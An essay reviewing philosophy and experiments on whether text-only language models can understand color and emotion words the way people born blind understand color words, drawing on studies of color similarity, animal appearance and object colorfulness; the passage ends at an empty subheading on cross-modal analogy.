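# One missing sense versus no senses or bodily feeling at all: can a text-only model ground its words as blind people ground color words?

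## The comparison between blind speakers and text-only models

People who are blind from birth talk about color competently. They largely agree with sighted people about which colors are alike, and they can explain why two bananas are more likely to match in color than two pairs of pants. They learned much of this from what other people say and write. Since the early 2020s, philosophers and AI researchers have cited this fact in a dispute about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these models are trained only on text. If a person who has never seen red can understand "red" through language, perhaps a text-only model can understand it in the same way, and perhaps "pain" and "grief" too.

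In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Agüera y Arcas (2022) compares LaMDA, a Google chatbot, with Helen Keller, the deafblind American author. Keller wrote that pink made her think of a baby's cheek or a southern breeze, and that she knew two reds, one of warm blood and the other of hell and hate. Agüera y Arcas thinks color could enter Keller's world only through linguistic association and metaphor. LaMDA has no nose, but when asked about smell, it named a spring rain shower and the desert after rain. He thinks the associations behind that answer are like Keller's in that they rest on language and, through language, on other people's experiences. An earlier online version, *Do large language models understand us?*, makes the stronger claim that Keller's passage should give pause to anyone who denies that LaMDA could understand "redness".

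Other researchers make more modest use of what blind people know. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) cites this knowledge as a reason to look for the structure of color space in text-only models. In *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, LNU, Pernell and colleagues compare language models with sighted and congenitally blind adults to find out how language captures sensory experience. Stanford (2025) described a similar test involving emotion, in which people and a text-only model were asked what color anger is.

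Written out in steps, the stronger argument is this:

1. People born blind have never seen color.
2. They understand color words all the same, because they learned them through language.
3. So language can supply an understanding of words for experiences that a speaker has never had.
4. A text-only model has learned from an enormous amount of language.
5. So a text-only model could understand color words, and words for bodily feelings and emotions.

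The main objection is to step 3. A blind person lacks one sense but keeps the others, along with movement, bodily feeling and emotion. A text-only model has none of these. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the evidence from blind people to explain how a model could pick up sensory information from text, but they also note that blind people, unlike models, have touch and hearing. Agüera y Arcas had seen the difficulty too. The earlier version describes a human in LaMDA's position as extremely well read, but deaf and blind, without touch, taste or smell, dissociated from the body, incapable of visceral responses, and amnesiac. No such person has testified about what "red" means.

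Keller was not such a person. Chalmers (2024) points out in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that she had touch, smell, taste and the bodily senses, and that she was not deafblind from birth. Her color scheme reflects these senses. She may well have learned to link "pink" to a baby's cheek through language, but she could also touch a cheek and feel a breeze, whereas LaMDA has only the link.

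Some of the literature overlooks the difference between lacking one sense and lacking all of them. *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2026) notes that blind people succeed at tasks about the meaning of color words without visual input, and suggests that sensorimotor representations may therefore not be necessary for processing meaning. But the evidence concerns only vision, while the conclusion also covers touch and movement, which blind participants have.

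A blind speaker's other senses may help her understand "red" indirectly, even though nobody can feel or hear that a tomato is red. This is a problem for the otherwise reasonable defense that a model without those senses is missing nothing relevant to the word. Suppose someone tells a blind child that red is the color of ripe tomatoes, and that faces turn red when people are hot or ashamed. The child has handled tomatoes and has been hot and ashamed, so the explanation uses words that already mean something to her.

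Blind children's language learning fits this picture fairly well, but not perfectly. According to *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026), their grammar develops on the same timetable as that of sighted children, and hearing, touch and social contact can make up for most of what vision would otherwise provide. They have fewer words for things that people see but never touch, such as the moon, so the remaining senses seem to matter to vocabulary. Yet they use "look", "see" and color words appropriately from an early age, although touch does not supply those either.

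How serious the objection is depends on what the comparison is meant to show. Blind speakers are a strong counterexample to the claim that nobody can understand a visual word without vision, whether or not any model resembles them. Trott uses the evidence this way in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, and adds that it does not make blind people and language models comparable. To give a positive reason to think that a model understands "red", the comparison would also have to show that the model resembles blind speakers in whatever makes their understanding possible, and whether it does is disputed.

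Bender (2024) also objects to the comparison on moral grounds. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'*, she argues that Agüera y Arcas cannot show that models have internal lives or relationships, and so dehumanizes blind and Deafblind people by likening them, because of their disability, to something clearly not human. Bender (2026) repeats this argument in slides. The objection applies more strongly to some versions of the comparison than to others. One can ask which sources of meaning a person and a program share without assuming that they are alike in any other way.

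### Training on text alone

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains how training sets them. Software first cuts hundreds of billions of words of text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors of the preceding tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. For example, if the text is "when they laughed at him his face went red", the model might give "red" a probability of 0.2 and "pale" 0.1 for the last word. Training compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows and adjusts the network's numbers so that "red" becomes a little more probable in that context and the alternatives a little less.

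The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the error is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce the largest errors. After very many such corrections, tokens that occur in similar contexts come to have similar vectors, so the vector for "red" is closer to the one for "scarlet" than to the one for "Tuesday".

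Developers usually add a second stage of training based on people's judgments of the model's answers. For LaMDA, according to Agüera y Arcas, raters labeled a few thousand sample turns of dialogue for whether each reply was sensible and specific. The raters have bodies and senses, but the model receives only their judgments of the text.

A text-only model receives no light, sound or pressure. Its training text comes from people who see, hear and feel, and their experience influenced which words they put together. Anything the model learns about color has to come from those patterns of word use.

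### What counts as a sense

The claim that a model lacks every sense depends on which senses are counted. School lists stop at sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. Psychologists add proprioception, the sense of the position and movement of one's limbs, and interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, including heartbeat, breath, hunger and nausea. Chalmers includes both, and Yang and colleagues test models on interoceptive words, such as those for hunger and satiety, alongside words for the five external senses. The longer list widens the gap between a blind speaker, who lacks one sense, and a text-only model, which lacks them all. Including interoception also matters a good deal for emotion, because people who say they are afraid are often partly reporting a pounding heart or a turning stomach.

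Chalmers distinguishes three strands in the ordinary notion of a sense: input from outside, a rich sort of experience, and an analog or picture-like form of representation. If any one of these is enough, text input counts as a sense, and a text-only model has one. This matters little for the comparison, because calling text input a sense does not remove the doubt about whether words can get their meaning from other words. Here, a sense means a channel through which the world or one's own body affects one other than by description. By this definition, a blind reader of Braille has a sense in addition to the text, because she feels the dots under her fingertips.

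### The symbol grounding problem

Philosophers have long doubted that anyone can learn what "red" means from words alone. The empiricists John Locke, in the seventeenth century, and David Hume, in the eighteenth, held that the mind builds complex ideas out of simple ones, and that a simple idea such as red or sweet comes only through the senses. Hume wrote that "all our simple ideas in their first appearance are derived from simple impressions." He counted passions and emotions among the impressions, so the principle covers grief as well as red. On this view, a person born blind can learn that tomatoes are "red", but only as an arbitrary fact. The cognitive neuroscientist Marina Bedny, quoted by the US National Eye Institute, describes this as a common intuition going back to Locke. She thinks her group's work with blind people suggests the opposite, that people can gain a deep understanding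 from talk.

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, turned the suspicion into a problem about machines. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would look up a word and find more unknown characters, whose entries lead to still others, without ever reaching a meaning. Harnad thinks this would be difficult but perhaps feasible for someone who already speaks another language, since code-breakers do something similar by relying on a first language and experience of the world, but impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language. Harnad adds in a footnote that it would not help to have all of Chinese literature as well, roughly the kind of material that text-only models would be given decades later.

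Harnad's solution is to ground some words directly, by connecting them to an ability to recognize things from their effects on the senses. Other words can then inherit their grounding from these. A person who can recognize horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra the first time they see one.

The blind speaker is much more like the code-breaker than like the learner with no first language, because most of the words around "red" already connect to something she has touched, heard or felt. But if Locke and Hume are right that red is simple, it has no parts to describe, so "red", unlike "zebra", can't be defined using grounded words.

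Harnad's verdict of "impossible" does not settle whether a text-only model can ground its words. It rests on an intuition about a dictionary, which holds far less information about how people use words than billions of ordinary sentences do. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits to surprise at what ChatGPT can do but keeps to the original position, arguing that its verbal grounding is parasitic on the direct sensorimotor grounding of human speakers. Harnad adds that ChatGPT lacks feeling, including whatever it feels like to understand a sentence. This is a separate deficit, since a robot with cameras and hands might gain sensorimotor grounding and still lack feeling.

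### Reference, relational structure and experiential content

Bedny and Locke can both be partly right, because "understanding a word" can mean several things. Grounding, in the broadest sense, is whatever connects a word to something other than more words. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five notions of grounding. Two of them, which concern agreement between conversation partners and looking up facts in a database, matter little here. The distinctions that follow are adapted from the other three.

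Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or property it picks out in the world. "Red" picks out a color that ripe tomatoes and fire engines share, and "grief" picks out a state people are in after a death or some other grave loss.

Relational structure is the pattern of likeness and difference among meanings. For example, red is closer to orange than to green, and grief is closer to sorrow than to irritation and usually outlasts both. Someone could know many of these relations without being able to pick a red thing out of a pile.

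Experiential content is the part of a concept that comes from having had the experience, such as how red looks or how grief feels, with its heaviness and loss of appetite. It is similar to what Coelho Mollo and Millière call sensorimotor grounding, the connection between a concept and sensory representations, but a robot might have that connection without feeling anything.

A system can learn how words relate to one another without its words referring to anything in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a hyperintelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways and learns the patterns in their signals so well that it can answer in place of either. The octopus knows how the signals relate to one another, but most people's intuition is that its signal for "coconut" does not refer to coconuts.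 Coelho Mollo and Millière resist extending that verdict to every language model. They also argue that senses alone would not secure reference, since tying a word to an inner image only ties one representation to another, and something must still connect the image to the world.

Separating reference, structure and experience makes the move from color to emotion look much less secure than the argument suggests. A blind speaker can refer to red and knows much of the structure of color, but lacks the experience of how red looks. The same speaker has full, firsthand experience of grief. Blindness therefore gives no example of someone who learned an emotion word through language without having felt the emotion. A human parallel for the model's use of "grief" would have to be a person who had never felt anything like grief.

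Most leading models now accept images as well as text, a change that the forum post *LLMs are stuck in Plato's cave* attributes to an elephant being much easier to grasp from a picture than from a description. Text-only models are therefore more a test case than a typical product. Chalmers (2023), in *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, distinguishes "pure" from "multimodal" language models. The pure kind remains useful because only language can explain what it gets right. A model with text and images has some counterpart of sight, the one sense a blind person lacks, but it still differs from a sighted person because it has no touch, smell, hunger or heartbeat.

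A word for something one has never experienced might get its meaning from what other speakers say, by analogy with another sense, from words one did learn by experience, from bodily feeling, or by deference to people who know better. How well the comparison holds depends on which of these routes are open to blind speakers, to text-only models, or to both.

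## What language alone teaches about color

Blind people can learn about color from what others say in two ways. They can learn from how people use color words, both by remembering stated facts, such as that school buses are yellow, and by picking up unstated patterns, such as "blue" often appearing near "ice" and "sea". They can also infer facts about color from causes and purposes. Someone who knows what stop signs are for can work out that they should all be the same color, even if nobody has said so. Text gives a language model plenty of word patterns, but it is harder to tell whether the model also makes such inferences, because it may have read the answer somewhere.

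### The color circle

Sighted people's judgments of which colors are alike form a circle that runs from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. In the 1970s, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper asked six adults who were blind from birth to compare colors by name. Their judgments showed almost no trace of the circle and fell into two loose clusters, warm colors and cool colors. Marmor (1978) ran a similar experiment with more people and got a different result.

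Marmor recruited 48 college students. Sixteen had been totally blind since the age of six months or earlier, 16 had lost their sight later, at about fifteen on average, and 16 could see. Each student sorted 36 cards, in print or Braille, showing every pair of nine color names, from the most similar pair to the least similar. Marmor then applied multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the distances between them match the judged similarities as closely as possible. If a student ranks yellow and orange as the most similar pair and red and green as the least similar, yellow and orange end up close together on the map and red and green far apart.

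The circle appeared in the maps of all three groups. The map for the early-blind students differed only in swapping two pairs of neighbors, gold with yellow and purple with violet. But the early-blind students disagreed with one another much more than the sighted students did. The maps accounted for 79 percent of the variation in the sighted students' rankings and only 44 percent in those of the early-blind students. For one early-blind student the figure was 83 percent, which is within the sighted range, and for another it was 8 percent. So some blind people know the color circle about as well as sighted people do, and others hardly know it at all. Marmor suggests that Shepard and Cooper's six participants may have been too few to include a blind person who knew it well. In Shepard and Cooper's 1992 results, the totally blind participants still fell outside the range of people with normal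 color vision, although they overlapped with some color-blind people. Saysani, Corballis and Corballis (2018) later found that blind people know a good deal about which colors are alike.

Few of Marmor's early-blind students thought they had learned this at school. They mostly credited chance conversations about colorful things, such as rubies and sunsets, and advice on how to dress for sighted people. Five said they had thought of the rainbow or the color wheel while sorting the cards, but the circle produced by the ten who had not was no worse. People seem able to piece the circle together from scattered remarks, without memorizing the order of the spectrum.

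Bedny and Kim, in *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, tested how people judge color comparisons. It sounds natural to call one red fruit redder than another, but odd to call it redder than a blue one. Twenty congenitally blind adults rated such sentences much as sighted adults did, though the similarity of the two colors affected the blind adults' ratings less.

Marmor thought these students still lacked one part of the meaning of color words, the ability to recognize what the words name. They knew how the words relate to one another, but if they suddenly gained sight, they could not point to the red things in a room. Psychologists once criticized this as "verbalism", the use of words with little understanding behind them. Critics now make a similar complaint about language models. Bedny and colleagues (2019) recount the charge and the answer that Barbara Landau and Lila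 Gleitman gave to it in the 1980s. Landau and Gleitman studied a blind four-year-old named Kelli, who understood that physical objects have colors and thoughts do not, and that only eyes can detect color. A child who merely repeated phrases would be unlikely to get that right.

### Why animal colors are hard to learn

Blind people do much worse with the colors of particular things, especially animals. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 congenitally blind and 20 sighted adults cards naming 30 animals and asked them to sort the cards into piles, once each by shape, skin texture and color. For each pair of animals, they calculated the share of each group that put the two in the same pile. The correlation between blind and sighted people's shares was .81 for shape, .77 for texture and .35 for color. Sighted people reliably put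 polar bears with sheep and swans because all three are white, but blind people's color piles contained no such groups.

Blind and sighted people agreed least about color, but they should have agreed most about it if blind people learn about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people tell them. Color was the easiest of the three properties to put into words. Sighted participants labeled their color piles with a word or two, such as "black and white", and agreed closely on the labels, whereas their descriptions of shape were long and varied from person to person.

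Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Their participants' answers fit this account well. About half of the blind participants wrongly thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 55 percent thought that sharks have scales, as most fish do. (Sharks do have tiny scales, but most sighted participants said "skin".) When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs. Most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Inferring from kind works poorly for color, since swans and crows are both birds but most swans are white and most crows are black.

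In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) objected that people don't necessarily mention a color often just because it is easy to describe. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for color descriptions of the same 30 animals. For 23 of them, the color that speakers mentioned most often was not the typical one. People say "white elephant" but seldom say that an elephant is gray, because their listeners already know. Only a quarter of the color descriptions were typical, so a blind person who remembered them all would still have odd beliefs about animal colors.

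This reply removes the main reason for thinking that blind people don't rely on description. It does not explain the giraffe and shark cases, which still look like inference from kind. Ostarek and colleagues accept that people make such inferences, but point out that people must first learn the kinds, probably also through language, so the two processes depend on each other. Kim and colleagues also admit that they can't fully rule out an older explanation from Locke. A sighted person who hears that polar bears are white can connect the fact to a memory of white, while a blind person has only a link between two words, which may be easier to forget.

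Even when blind people know an object's color, they may make little use of it. Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill (2007) studied how blind and sighted people judge the similarity of everyday things such as fruit and vegetables. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants named the colors of fruit and vegetables accurately but did not use color to group them. Kim and colleagues add that this was true even of people who correctly said that bananas are yellow. These participants seem to have known the color as a separate fact, whereas for a sighted person it is part of what makes a banana similar to a lemon.

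*Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* also reports that blind and sighted people differ more in how they compare birds and mammals than in how they compare places. Some of the difference over animals may have little to do with blindness, because appearance is not the only sensible basis for comparing them. The paper notes that sighted adults in industrialized societies rely heavily on appearance when they compare animals, while people who live closer to nature rely more on behavior and habitat.

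### How word patterns put "blue" near "cold"

People relate colors to one another, but they also associate red with heat and aggression, green with unripeness, and white with cleanliness. Saysani, Corballis and Corballis (2021) asked 12 congenitally blind and 20 sighted New Zealanders to rate nine color words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe, and calm to angry. The blind participants agreed with one another less than the sighted ones did, but the two groups' average ratings were very close.

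The ratings gave van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, a way to find out how much of this knowledge ordinary text contains. They added ratings from 130 sighted American students and tried to predict all of them with a word-embedding model, a much simpler relative of a language model that gives each word a single vector. The procedure has four steps:

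1. Train the model on a large body of text, in this case the fiction in a corpus of American English, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors.
2. Subtract the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot". The result is a direction that runs from cold toward hot.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between this direction and the vector for a color word. For "blue" the formula is cos(**hot** − **cold**, **blue**) = (**hot** − **cold**) · **blue** / (|**hot** − **cold**| |**blue**|). A higher value puts the color nearer the hot end.
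4. Do the same for every color word on every scale, and check whether the values predict people's ratings.

Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "hot" is (5, 1) and "cold" is (1, 4). Subtracting "cold" from "hot" gives (4, −3), which has length 5. If "red" is (4, 3), also of length 5, its cosine with that difference is (16 − 9) / 25, or 0.28. If "blue" is (5, 12), of length 13, its cosine is (20 − 36) / 65, or about −0.25. Red therefore scores as hotter than blue, although the calculation uses no measurement of heat or color.

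With the real vectors, the values predicted the ratings of both groups. The standardized effect, which would be 0 if the text were no help, was .40 for sighted participants and .33 for blind ones. These effects are moderate. A program that had learned only which words occur together in novels and stories could partly predict how both groups rate colors, but much of the variation remained unexplained. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found a similar pattern for a single association. Early blind participants also judged red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted participants did.

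To find where the model's information about color came from, van Paridon and Lupyan deleted parts of the text and trained it again. Removing every sentence that contained both a color word and a word from one of the scales, as in "red hot" or "blue with cold", made no real difference. They then asked 100 sighted students to name something they associated with both halves of a pair, such as "ice" for blue and cold. Removing every sentence that contained one of the common answers, of which there were only 242, weakened the predictions substantially.

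Which sentences are deleted seems to matter more than how many. The first deletion removed about 1 percent of the text and the second 31 percent, so some of the damage might come from having less text to learn from. But another deletion, which removed words close in meaning to the color and scale words, took out 80 percent of the text and did less harm.

So the model connects "blue" with "cold" mainly because both occur with the same other words. One of the most useful sentences for moving "blue" toward "cold" was about cold seaside air that smelled of fish and pine. The sentence does not mention blue, but people elsewhere call the sea and air blue. A blind listener could learn the association the same way, without anyone telling her that blue is a cold color.

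### From word vectors to language models

A projection checks one scale at a time, whereas *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* compared the whole arrangement of color words inside text-only language models with the arrangement of colors in human vision. It represented human vision with CIELAB, a three-dimensional color space in which the distance between two colors corresponds to how different they look. Fifty-one people had named each of 330 color samples, and each color word's position in CIELAB was the average position of the samples they gave that name. The researchers also put each word into simple sentences about things that come in many colors, such as skirts and fans, and averaged the vectors each model produced for it. They then calculated the similarity between every pair of 18 common color words, once from the CIELAB positions and once from each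 model's vectors, and compared the two lists.

The match was weak but better than chance. BERT, a widely used Google model from 2018, reached a rank correlation of at most .24 in this setup. On this measure, 1 means that the two lists put every pair in the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated. A value of .24 means that, for two random pairs of colors, the model and human vision agree about 62 percent of the time on which pair is more alike, compared with 50 percent by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colors, the correlations were no longer significant.

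The results of a second test look much stronger, but they partly reflect how people name colors. The researchers fitted a linear formula that converts word vectors into positions in color space. For color samples left out of the fitting, it predicted positions much better than a control with shuffled colors did. Each sample's vector was an average over the names that sighted people had given it, so samples with similar names already had similar vectors. Simple counts of neighboring words also did almost as well as the language models, which suggests that the test is not very demanding.

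Larger versions of BERT matched human vision better, with a best correlation of .08 for the smallest version, .16 for a medium-sized one and .24 for the largest. Statements of the form "the banana is yellow" gave no special advantage. Color words matched human vision better when they described many different things than when they appeared mainly in fixed phrases such as "Red Army". Like van Paridon and Lupyan's deletions, this suggests that most of the learning comes from incidental uses of color words.

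Later models are much better at this sort of task. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* extends the approach from color to the other senses and links the results to what congenitally blind people know. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* reports that when OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 rates how well colors go with concepts, its ratings correlate strongly with people's. But the paper groups GPT-4 with models that learn from images as well as text, so this result is weaker evidence about text alone than results from older, clearly text-only models.

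### Inferring color from causes

In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and two colleagues argue that blind people's weak knowledge of animal colors doesn't mean their understanding of color is patchy in general. They distinguish knowing which color a thing has from knowing why it has a color and how much the color varies. In an article for the British Psychological Society, Barratt describes this understanding as an intuitive theory of color, which people can apply to things they have never encountered.

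The researchers asked 20 blind and 19 sighted adults about 54 kinds of object. For each one, participants gave the usual color, explained it, and judged how likely two examples were to match. They often disagreed about the color, but even a wrong answer could come with a reasonable explanation. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind participant who said that polar bears are black because black would absorb heat and keep the bear warm. The answer is wrong about how a polar bear looks, but it relies on a true belief about dark colors and sunlight, and on the assumption that an animal's color might benefit it.

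Blind and sighted people gave very similar answers about whether two objects of the same kind would be the same color. Someone who has never seen a stop sign or a car can work out that two stop signs are more likely to match than two cars, because a stop sign's color helps it serve its purpose, while a car works equally well in any color.

People might have heard enough about cars and stop signs to remember the answers, so the researchers also invented objects. Participants imagined an explorer on a remote island and heard about objects such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand or a triangular yellow gadget the size of a thumb. They then judged whether another of the same kind would have the same color. *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that blind and sighted participants made identical judgments. No one could have learned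 these objects' colors from conversation, so participants must have worked out the answers from the kind of object described.

### Fairy tale books and instruction manuals

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) tested inferences about color in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked 19 congenitally blind adults, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colors each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects formed 30 pairs with similar shapes, but having many colors served a purpose for only one object in each pair. For example, a fairy tale book is colorful to hold a child's attention, while bright colors in an instruction manual would be useless or distracting. Another pair consisted of fruit candies, whose colors signal flavors, and mild painkillers.

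Blind people gave more colors to the fairy tale book and its counterparts, by as large a margin as sighted people did. A separate group had rated how much having many colors would help each object do its job. These ratings predicted blind people's estimates (a correlation of .82) about as well as sighted people's (.84).

The explanations differed more. A sighted participant recalled that the fairy tale books at home were colorful. A blind participant reasoned that such books are usually for children and that colors grab a child's attention. For the manual, a blind participant reasoned that it would need a single color so that people could find it among other booklets. GPT-4's explanation was that most manuals it had "seen" had a base color, an accent color and black text. A text-only model has seen no manuals, so this explanation is a poor guide to how it arrived at the number. It may just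 resemble what people write when asked this question.

Hauptman and colleagues measured agreement in two ways:

| Comparison | All 60 artifacts | Differences within the 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | .72 | .86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | .59 | .51 |
| GPT-4 with blind people | .50 | .60 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | .50 | .23 (not significant) |

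Readers can compare the rows within each column, but the two columns are not directly comparable. For the first, the researchers compared each person's estimates with a group average or with GPT-4's estimates, then averaged the results. For the second, they used only the group averages, in which individual quirks tend to cancel out.

On the full set, GPT-4 agreed equally well with blind and sighted people, but less well than the two groups agreed with each other. Part of this agreement requires only the broad distinction that children's things are colorful and technical things are not, which is enough to produce a fair correlation.

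Comparing the differences within pairs is a more demanding test. If someone gives the fairy tale book nine colors and the manual two, the difference is seven. If they give fruit candies five and painkillers one, it is four. Correlating these differences across all 30 pairs tests whether two groups agree on which pairs differ more. Because both objects in a pair have a similar shape, knowing what books or capsules are generally like doesn't help much.

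Here GPT-4's answers tracked those of blind people but did not reliably track those of sighted people, probably because sighted people can remember seeing actual objects. A fairy tale book they have seen may have more or fewer colors than its purpose suggests, and sighted people share many such memories, which would explain why they agree so closely with one another. Blind people and GPT-4 have no visual memories, so they have to rely on what people say about these things and what the things are for. As a result, they depart from the sighted answers in some of the same places.

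This is the closest these experiments come to showing a direct resemblance between a model and blind speakers, but it is limited evidence. With only 30 pairs, a correlation of .23 is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to about .5. The result also comes from a single version of GPT-4, dated June 2023, which newer models have long since surpassed. Similar answers can also come from different processes, and Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colorfulness in partly different ways. GPT-4 also made at least one large mistake. It rated tape for scrapbooking as far more colorful than anything else it rated, while blind people rated it only a little above average and sighted people rated it below average.

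Hauptman and colleagues also say the study shows that people can learn about colorfulness "from language alone", which is too strong for the blind participants. They have probably tasted fruit candies of different flavors, turned the pages of books and dealt with bored children, so their understanding of what the objects are for need not come only from language. Their success shows what a person can do by combining language with other experience. GPT-4 had no such experience, so its success is better evidence of how much text contains about what objects are for.

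### The advantage of reading more

Models are often better than blind people at naming the typical colors of particular objects. In the experiments by Kim, Bedny and colleagues, all the sighted participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, but only half of the blind participants did. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 readily gives "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, and that modern language models' answers generally match sighted people's intuitions.

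The obvious explanation is the amount of text. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, point out that language models are trained on orders of magnitude more language than any person encounters. By a rough calculation, someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for fifty years would take in about 550 million words, while a model trained on 300 billion words would have processed more than five hundred times as many. A person may never hear what color an axolotl is, but the fact is likely to appear repeatedly in that much text.

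More text would not help a model that simply counted words, because people so often mention the unusual color. A system that named the color occurring most often with each animal would get most of the 30 animals in the subtitles wrong. In *Learning about color from language* (2025), Qiawen Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan extended the work on word patterns by looking at the colors of objects. According to Hauptman and colleagues' summary of the results, smaller language models sometimes fail to learn the colors that sighted people would give, and raw frequency can mislead them into answers such as "green" for a banana. Blind people do not seem to make that mistake. A larger model can presumably use more of the context, such as the fact that writers tend to mention a green banana when it is not ready to eat.

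On facts about color, the comparison with blind speakers understates what a text-only model can do. Such a model can know more reliably than blind people do that a polar bear is white, so their knowledge doesn't set the limit of what language can teach. Blind people's gaps exist partly because one person can read and remember only a small fraction of what has been written.

The same results also show that blind people can reason about color from little information. The participant who had never learned the color of a polar bear could still offer a sensible reason for a polar bear's color, and blind people judged imaginary gems just as sighted people did. Hauptman and colleagues think people rely on inference because it takes less memory than storing a separate fact about every object, and because it also works for objects that nobody has described.

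### Does language contain a model of the world?

Lupyan and colleagues offer a general explanation of why text teaches so much. They argue that a vocabulary is a collection of useful distinctions that earlier speakers worked out and passed on, not just a set of labels for things everyone would notice anyway. For example, few people could invent number words, but almost anyone can learn them, and people without them have trouble keeping track of exact quantities. To predict the next word well, a learning system has to recover some of the structure that led people to write what they did. They conclude that a sufficiently powerful learner exposed to language acquires "a compressed model of the world", including how things look to people and what causes what.

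The work on color supports much of this. The fiction in the American corpus associates blue with cold, though nobody wrote it to teach readers that. Text-only models recovered some of how human vision arranges colors from sentences about other matters, and larger models recovered more. Blind people, who have far less text to learn from than the models, pick up the color circle from talk about sunsets and clothes. In all these cases, the learner picked up relations that the sentences did not spell out.

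Compression also loses information, however. People leave out what their listeners can see or already know, so an elephant's usual gray is harder to learn from conversation than an unusual color would be. Words also divide continuous colors into a few named ones, so someone who knows only that cherries and raspberries are both "red" can't tell how their reds differ. Text therefore covers the visible world unevenly. Lupyan and colleagues partly allow for this by describing what models learn as the human *umwelt*, the world as it appears to a particular kind of creature. But people seldom mention much of that world.

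Color knowledge learned from language may also remain separate from color knowledge gained by sight. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* describes brain studies that found two forms of color knowledge in sighted people, one derived from language and one from the senses, but only the first in people born blind. If Lupyan and colleagues are right, text can supply a rich version of the language-derived form, but that is no reason to think it supplies the sensory form too.

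The phrase "sufficiently powerful" makes the claim hard to refute. If a small model says that bananas are green, a defender can always reply that it was not powerful enough. The claim predicts that such errors should become rarer as models grow, and so far they have. But they would also become rarer if larger models simply remembered more of what they read. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 has anything like a causal model of why objects are colorful or imitates human inference by drawing on a vast memory.

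A better test would use questions that nobody has answered in writing. Kim and Bedny invented gems and gadgets for this purpose, but newer models may have been trained on the published examples, so a fair test would need new ones. If a text-only model judged newly invented objects as people do, and changed its answers appropriately when told that a gadget's color warns of danger or is only paint, memory for stated colors could not explain its answers. The model would have to be using something it had learned about why things have the colors they do.

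## Understanding color by analogy with the other senses

Sighted people often explain color to blind people by saying that red is hot, or that yellow is like a high note. These are cross-modal analogies, which liken something perceived through a sense the listener lacks to something perceived through a sense she has. A text-only model can learn them too, since they are expressed in words, but it has only text about heat and high notes, whereas the blind listener has felt and heard them.

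### Scarlet and the sound of a trumpet

John Locke told the best-known story about such an analogy in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690; quoted in JF Ptak Science Books, 2019). A studious blind man had long tried to understand visible things with the help of his books and friends. One day he boasted that he finally understood what "scarlet" meant. A friend asked what it was, and he answered that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

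Locke meant the story as an example of failure, since he held that words cannot supply a simple idea such as scarlet. Elsewhere in the *Essay*, he imagines a child who grows up seeing only black and white. He thought this child would have no more idea of scarlet than someone who has never tasted pineapple has of its flavor.

The blind man's answer looks better when we consider how he could use it. Scarlet stands out from other colors much as a trumpet's loud, piercing sound stands out from other instruments. People use trumpets for alarms and ceremonies, and scarlet for warnings and dress uniforms. If he thought of scarlet as the trumpet among colors, he would rightly expect it to suit a parade better than a sickroom. He would have learned some of the relational structure of color, although he still would not know how scarlet looks.

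Research on how people match the senses gives some support to this kinder reading. In *Coloured hearing, colour music, colour organs*, Spence and Di Stefano (2022) review centuries of attempts to pair colors with sounds. They agree with the art historian Ernst Gombrich, who advised focusing "not on likeness of elements but on structural relationships". By that standard, a trumpet blast matches scarlet if its place among sounds resembles scarlet's place among colors, even though the blast itself is nothing like a color.

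### What "red is hot, blue is cold" carries over

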